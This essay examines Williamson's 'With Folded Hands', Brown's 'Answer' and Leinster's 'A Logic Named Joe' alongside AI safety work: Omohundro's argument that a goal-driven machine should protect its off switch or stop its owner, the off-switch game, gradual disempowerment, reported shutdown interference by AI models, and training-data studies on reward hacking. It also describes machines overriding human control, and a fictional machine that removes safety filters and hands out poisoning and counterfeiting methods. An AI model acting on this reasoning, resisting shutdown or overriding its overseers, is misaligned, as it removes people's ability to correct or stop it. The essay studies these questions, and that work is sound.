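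The driving ban is the easiest of the humanoids' rules to defend, since Underhill has just driven through cross traffic without noticing. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argued against protecting adults from themselves but allowed society to restrain people who endanger others. A town might reasonably vote to keep human drivers off its roads, and it could reverse the decision if it regretted it. The humanoids imposed their ban without a vote, and nobody can repeal it. The ban on opening one's own bathroom door is harder to defend, because it protects only the person who wants to open it.

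*John Stuart Mill on Benevolent Dictators* notes that Mill made an exception for people who still need others to take care of them, such as children. The humanoids extend this exception to everybody. One tells Underhill that he, like other human beings, can't distinguish good from evil. Good parents hand over more decisions as their children grow up, but the humanoids' care never ends, and it leaves people with less practice at looking after themselves. This difference remains even if, as a defender might argue, a humanoid is further above an adult than an adult is above a child.

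After the surgery Sledge is healthier and apparently happier than he has been in decades. Anyone who thinks that only feelings matter has to call this an improvement. The view that people should get what they want doesn't clearly rule out the surgery, because the humanoids changed what he wants. Someone who objects has to give weight to the wishes he had before the operation, or hold that his false belief that he never made the humanoids is bad for him. He agreed to their "total service", but he was lying on the floor with a failing heart, and nobody told him that it would affect his memory.

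Underhill's fear of an operation leads him to say, in his last speech, that he is happy. Once people know that a machine will treat unhappiness as a fault to repair, their reports of happiness are no longer good evidence that they are happy.

### Williamson's account, his readers and the sequel

Williamson connected the story with the atomic bomb, but he also told McCaffery that a more direct source was his own unfinished story about an astronaut whose robot companion could withstand gravity, heat and radiation that would hurt a man. The unfinished story made him think about the many ways people are inferior to machines, and he wrote in his notes that the perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive.

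Williamson saw his own childhood in the story only much later. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Mexico, where his mother feared scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers and kept him in a crib too long. He felt overprotected "by people whom I couldn't hate because I loved them", which fits a story whose oppressors are unfailingly kind. But he had been through two years of psychoanalysis and was interpreting his work some forty years later, so this is better evidence of what the story came to mean to him than of how he wrote it.

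The Libertarian Futurist Society gave "With Folded Hands" its Prometheus Hall of Fame award in 2018. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, an appreciation for the society, Stoddard treats the story as a reply to Asimov, who had stated the Three Laws five years earlier. In his 2006 essay, Stoddard also reads both writers' robots as representing government. He thinks Asimov's resemble public agencies as liberals of the time saw them, obedient to the voters, while Williamson's resemble the same agencies as conservatives saw them, taking away freedom in the name of protection. He adds that the humanoids end up running all production, like the state in a socialist programme. The property transfers in the story fit this reading well, but the humanoids win their first customers with a better product and a free trial, so a critic of private monopolies could use the story almost as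 easily.

Williamson may have disliked the political reading. In a comment on the website of the publisher Galaxy Press, a reader named Richard Centner recalls that when he suggested it, Williamson answered "That's not it at all" and said the story was about misused technology. But when McCaffery suggested in an interview that the humanoids could stand for any protection that becomes a constraint, and mentioned governments protecting citizens from themselves, Williamson said "Exactly". He also thought total freedom could be as destructive as total control. The interview is stronger evidence than a remembered conversation, though the two are consistent if Williamson objected only to treating the story as purely political.

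The sequel, better known as the novel *The Humanoids*, ran in Astounding from March to May 1948 as "...And Searching Mind", according to Risingshadow's *With Folded Hands... And Searching Mind*. This time Campbell, who was interested in Joseph Rhine's research on psychic powers at Duke University, proposed an ending in which people use such powers against the humanoids. Williamson read Rhine and was half persuaded for a few days. He had planned for the humanoids to acquire the powers themselves and brainwash everyone, with the end told from the viewpoint of people who believed they were happy.

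Williamson's published ending to *The Humanoids* was ambiguous. He told McCaffery that about fifty newspapers reviewed the book and no two reviewers read the ending the same way. He considered it unsatisfactory and tried an alternative in *The Humanoid Touch* (1980). The subject itself probably causes some of the confusion. If the humanoids can make anybody content, a character's eventual praise for them doesn't show whether they deserve it.

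### The humanoids and later arguments about AI

AI safety papers seem to rarely cite Williamson, but Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026) does. Clark credits Forster, Williamson and Asimov with first picturing a humanity that machines manage rather than destroy, with its authority "intact in form and idle in force", but does not acknowledge them as an influence.

Clark argues that a machine whose goal is human welfare has no reason to kill everyone, because that would defeat the goal. But if it regards the goal as settled, it has a reason to stop people from ever overriding it, and it may be able to do this without hurting anybody. Even if it had to hurt the few people who hold the override, their suffering would barely change the total welfare of mankind. Under his simplifying assumptions, this harm deters the machine only if the share of people who hold the override is at least as large as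 the share of its goal that it would gain by capturing them. If it would gain 1 per cent, then 80 million people out of 8 billion would have to hold the override, whereas on Wing IV only Sledge had anything like one.

Clark treats the humanoids as an example of a directive taken literally, but his own argument is about a welfare goal that its makers have specified correctly. If he is right, a better-worded Directive alone would not have saved Sledge. Clark makes an exception for a machine that, unlike the brain Sledge built, is unsure whether its goal is right. Such a machine can have reason to defer to people if they are reasonably good judges, because an override may be evidence that it has made a mistake.

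Clark also mentions AI researcher Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", a machine with surveillance and policing powers to keep humanity safe from itself. Sledge had similarly wanted robots "able to save men from themselves".

The early part of Williamson's story also resembles the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in which humans slowly lose influence without machines seizing power at any one moment. Paul Christiano had earlier described a related danger in *What failure looks like*, that machine learning could lead to a slow catastrophe by making people better at getting what they can measure. In Two Rivers the customer wants the better robot, the salesman is glad to stop working and the bank backs the sounder firm. Each decision is reasonable on its own. Underhill loses his shop because he refuses to join in, and his refusal doesn't delay anything.

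The comparison with gradual disempowerment fails because the humanoids are one agent with one rule and a well-practised plan. One of them tells Underhill that the android trade is always the first to collapse. In gradual disempowerment, many systems with different owners and purposes could push people aside without anyone intending it. Sledge had a single target, and if his beam had worked, every humanoid should have stopped at once. There is no such target when people lose control through millions of separate bargains. But there is also no central brain defending those bargains, and people might still undo some of them if they noticed in time.

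## A machine that cannot be switched off

Sledge had to aim his weapon at a brain on another planet. In Brown's "Answer" (1954), a story that fits on one typewritten page, the man who wants to turn the machine off has the switch within arm's reach but still fails.

### One switch and one question

In Fredric Brown's "Answer", Dwar Ev solders the last connection with gold in front of a dozen television cameras. The connection will join the giant computers of all ninety-six billion populated planets in the universe into one calculator that combines the knowledge of all the galaxies. His colleague Dwar Reyn speaks briefly to an audience of trillions, and Dwar Ev throws the switch. The machine hums, and lights flash along a panel miles long.

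Dwar Ev gives his colleague Dwar Reyn the honour of asking the first question. Dwar Reyn asks whether there is a God, a question no single machine has been able to answer. The machine replies at once, "Yes, now there is a God." Suddenly afraid, Dwar Ev leaps for the switch. A bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

The builders in "Answer" go in a single step from separate computers to the most powerful machine they can make. They ask their first question only afterwards, so the machine has all its power before they learn anything about it. Their only safeguard is a switch that the machine can also reach, so the switch works only if the machine lets it. Sledge at least chose to make the machine brain he built tamper-proof, whereas nobody in "Answer" chose to make a machine that couldn't be switched off.

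The builders in Fredric Brown's "Answer" could have joined two planets first, then four, then eight, connecting all ninety-six billion in 37 steps. After each step, they could have asked questions and backed out. This would have helped only if something alarming had happened while the switch still worked, so a machine that behaved well for the first 36 steps would still have been fully connected.

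Dwar Reyn's question is also a poor test, because no machine had ever answered it and so nobody could check the reply. A sum with a known answer would have tested the wiring better, but it wouldn't have shown what the machine would do when someone tried to switch it off. Finding that out requires trying to switch it off, preferably while the machine is still small.

Brown gives the machine no motive for stopping Dwar Ev, and he doesn't explain how a calculator controls the weather. Joining computers together combines their information, but knowing how lightning forms isn't the same as being able to produce it. Someone who relies on an off switch can fairly reply that no real machine will control lightning. But they are still assuming that nothing else will prevent us from switching the machine off, and much more ordinary things might.

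### A machine in the cellar

Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" features a machine that cannot be switched off. Leinster was the pen name of Will F. Jenkins, and the story appeared under his real name in the March 1946 Astounding, according to the Computer History Museum. A logic is a household machine with a screen and keys that people use to make calls, watch programmes and look things up in the "tank", a building full of records linked to other tanks across the country.

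Joe is a logic with a manufacturing fault too small for the factory's gauges to detect, and he goes to a family with children. Once they leave him switched on, he disables the censor circuits throughout the network, and logics everywhere start offering to tell people how to do anything they want. When a repairman asks, for a joke, how to get rid of his wife, the screen gives him a recipe for poisoned soup. A boy of fourteen learns to counterfeit money. There are 54 more robberies than usual in 24 hours. Joe is just as helpful to a drunk who wants to sober up and to a researcher with a physics problem that his colleagues had worked on for thirty years.

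The narrator, another repairman, begs a technician to shut down the tank. The technician refuses, because the tank does the computing for every business and carries nearly all calls and broadcasts. Without it, he says, people would return to "a kind of civilization we have forgotten how to run". No lightning stops people from using this switch, but they depend on the tank too much to turn it off.

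The narrator then realises that a single logic must be causing the trouble. He goes to a coin-operated logic and asks where to find the one that can do such work, and the screen gives him the family's address. He swaps Joe for a normal logic, disconnects him and puts him in the cellar. This is easy only because the fault is in one replaceable machine and not in the tank, which could not have been swapped.

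Keeping Joe off may prove harder. Leinster's repairman, who narrates the story, knows that Joe could make him a couple of million dollars or tell him how an old man can avoid being old, and he hasn't ruled out plugging Joe in again. Unlike Dwar Ev, whose machine stops him from switching it off, the repairman can keep Joe off, but he may talk himself out of it.

In a BBC talk on 15 May 1951, Alan Turing conceded that people might be able to keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he said, people should feel greatly humbled as a species, much as if the pig or the rat had overtaken them. He thought the danger would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it came at all. Gonçalves (2023), who quotes the passage at length in *Irony with a Point*, reads such statements as satire with a serious point, directed partly at intellectuals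 who were guarding their own power. The remark is therefore a weak safety plan, and a machine more intelligent than its owners might also anticipate when they would turn off the power.

### Why a machine would protect its switch

Oddly, the network gives Joe away. The narrator worries that Joe will get suspicious, but logics can't lie, and Joe only wants to work properly, which for him means answering questions. He doesn't seem to consider that he won't be able to answer them once he is in the cellar.

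Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, considered that kind of loss in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. He later condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), where he wrote that a machine that aims to play good chess, and can't play when it is off, should try to avoid being turned off.

Suppose a robot always does what it expects will win the most games. It will win 100 games this year if it keeps running, but there is a one in ten chance that its owner will unplug it on the first day, so it will win 90 on average. Protecting the plug would take the time of one game, leaving it with 99 wins, so it protects the plug. This happens only if the robot knows about the plug and can protect it, and if nothing else in its goal gives it a reason to leave the plug alone.

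The same reasoning applies to most goals, because a machine can rarely pursue a goal while it is off. But, for example, a machine whose goal was good chess, no matter who played it, would let its owner replace it with a better player.

Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a piece on Omohundro's website, goes further. If the robot expects its owner to keep trying to switch it off, it has a reason to stop him permanently, since a goal that consists only of playing chess gives it no reason to avoid murder. This would explain Dwar Ev's death better than Brown does. Fusing the switch would have stopped him that day, but he knew how the machine was wired and might have found another way to turn it off. By the same logic, the machine should probably have killed Dwar Reyn next.

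Omohundro says that his nine-year-old nephew understands the argument, while very smart people keep disputing it. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of options its designers gave it to search. More computing power would help the program find better moves, but unplugging isn't a move, so the program could never act to prevent it.

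This objection is right about an ordinary chess program, but it doesn't cover a machine that can act in the world, as Omohundro's robot is supposed to. The objector anticipates this reply. An AI agent that can run commands on a computer may well be able to affect its own shutdown. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some AI models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down, even after being told to allow it, while others complied.

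### A machine with a reason to wait

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which a machine would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone. Their robot tries to do what is good for a particular person but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to switch it off or let it go ahead.

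Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of doing the person 10 points of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing her 10 points of harm. Acting at once is worth 6 minus 4, or 2 points on average. Switching itself off is worth nothing. If it waits for her decision, and she knows what is good for her, she will allow the plan when it helps and stop it when it doesn't. Waiting is then worth 6 points on average, so the robot does not disable the switch.

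Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its plan could turn out well or badly. The person's decision gives the robot information, and free information can't make a good decision-maker worse off. But a robot that is certain its plan is good has nothing to learn by waiting, so even a small chance that the person will press the switch by mistake gives it a reason to disable the switch.

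Real people make mistakes, so in the example the robot should wait as long as the person decides wrongly less than 40 per cent of the time, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that was 99 per cent sure of its plan would wait only for someone who was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. The safeguard therefore weakens as the machine grows more confident, even if its confidence is unjustified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that deferring isn't always desirable either, because a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

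Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is of little use. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about its goal only from the person at the switch. With another source, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

For Dwar Ev, the outcome would depend on how the machine interpreted his leap. If it doubted its own judgement, it could take his fear as evidence that something was wrong, but if it was sure of itself, it could put the fear down to panic. Brown's machine announces that it is God, which suggests it has little doubt. The off-switch game also assumes that the robot wants what is good for the person, and Brown gives no sign that his machine does.

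### How the story became a joke

"Answer" has spread widely, often without Brown's name. In July 2002 someone on a mailing list called it an "ancient joke". The writer Damien Broderick corrected them, saying that it was a famous story by Brown and had appeared in at least 17 anthologies (quoted in Kuecker 2002).

The joke may be older than Brown's story. *Inventing Gods* cites Alwyn Scott, who recalled in 2000 that a version circulated widely in the days of ENIAC, the room-sized American computer of the 1940s. In his version, engineers ask the most powerful computer ever conceived whether there is a God, and after several minutes of clicking it produces a card that reads "There is now." Broderick thought Brown's story might predate the routine use of punched cards in computers, but ENIAC already output its results on cards, so the card doesn't show which version came first. Scott was writing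 about half a century later and could easily have misdated the joke. Brown's is usually considered the earliest version.

In a television conversation with Bill Moyers, *Joseph Campbell and the Power of Myth* (1988), the mythologist Joseph Campbell, no relation to the magazine editor, told a version of the story about President Eisenhower and a room full of computers. His version has no switch, and nobody dies. An undated internet version, *Does God Exist*, also ends with "There is now", but its scientists add computing power in stages, and each time the machine answers that it doesn't have enough. They therefore run the intermediate tests that Brown's builders skipped, but learn nothing from them about what is coming.

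In June 2014, the comedian John Oliver asked Stephen Hawking on HBO why he couldn't beat a robot by unplugging it. Hawking replied with Brown's story, without naming the author, and ended it with lightning striking the plug "so it couldn't be turned off". The story works well as a reply to someone who assumes that the plug will always be available, although it relies on lightning to disable the plug.

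In 2015 the neuroscientist Christof Koch opened *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, his Scientific American review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, with "Answer". He gave Brown full credit and called the story prescient. Koch said that the danger from such a machine depends on its ultimate goals rather than on how smart it is, and Brown left those goals out. His review shows that people interested in AI risk remembered the story, but it isn't evidence that Bostrom or Omohundro got an argument from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from Turing and don't cite Brown.

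### Stories in training data

Stories could also influence machines directly, because language models learn from collections of text that include fiction about AI. In January 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported training a model on invented documents that described the company's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The training made the model more likely to reward hack, even though the documents contained no worked examples. Standard further training removed the most severe effects.

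Cameron Tice and colleagues went further in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models from the start on different amounts of text about AI. Extra documents about AI behaving badly made the models behave worse in tests, while extra documents about AI behaving well cut the rate of bad behaviour from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

Both teams added documents written by AI for the experiments. Neither tested "Answer", "With Folded Hands" or "The Last Evolution", and it would be hard to separate the effect of any one old story from the effect of everything else about machines in a model's training data.
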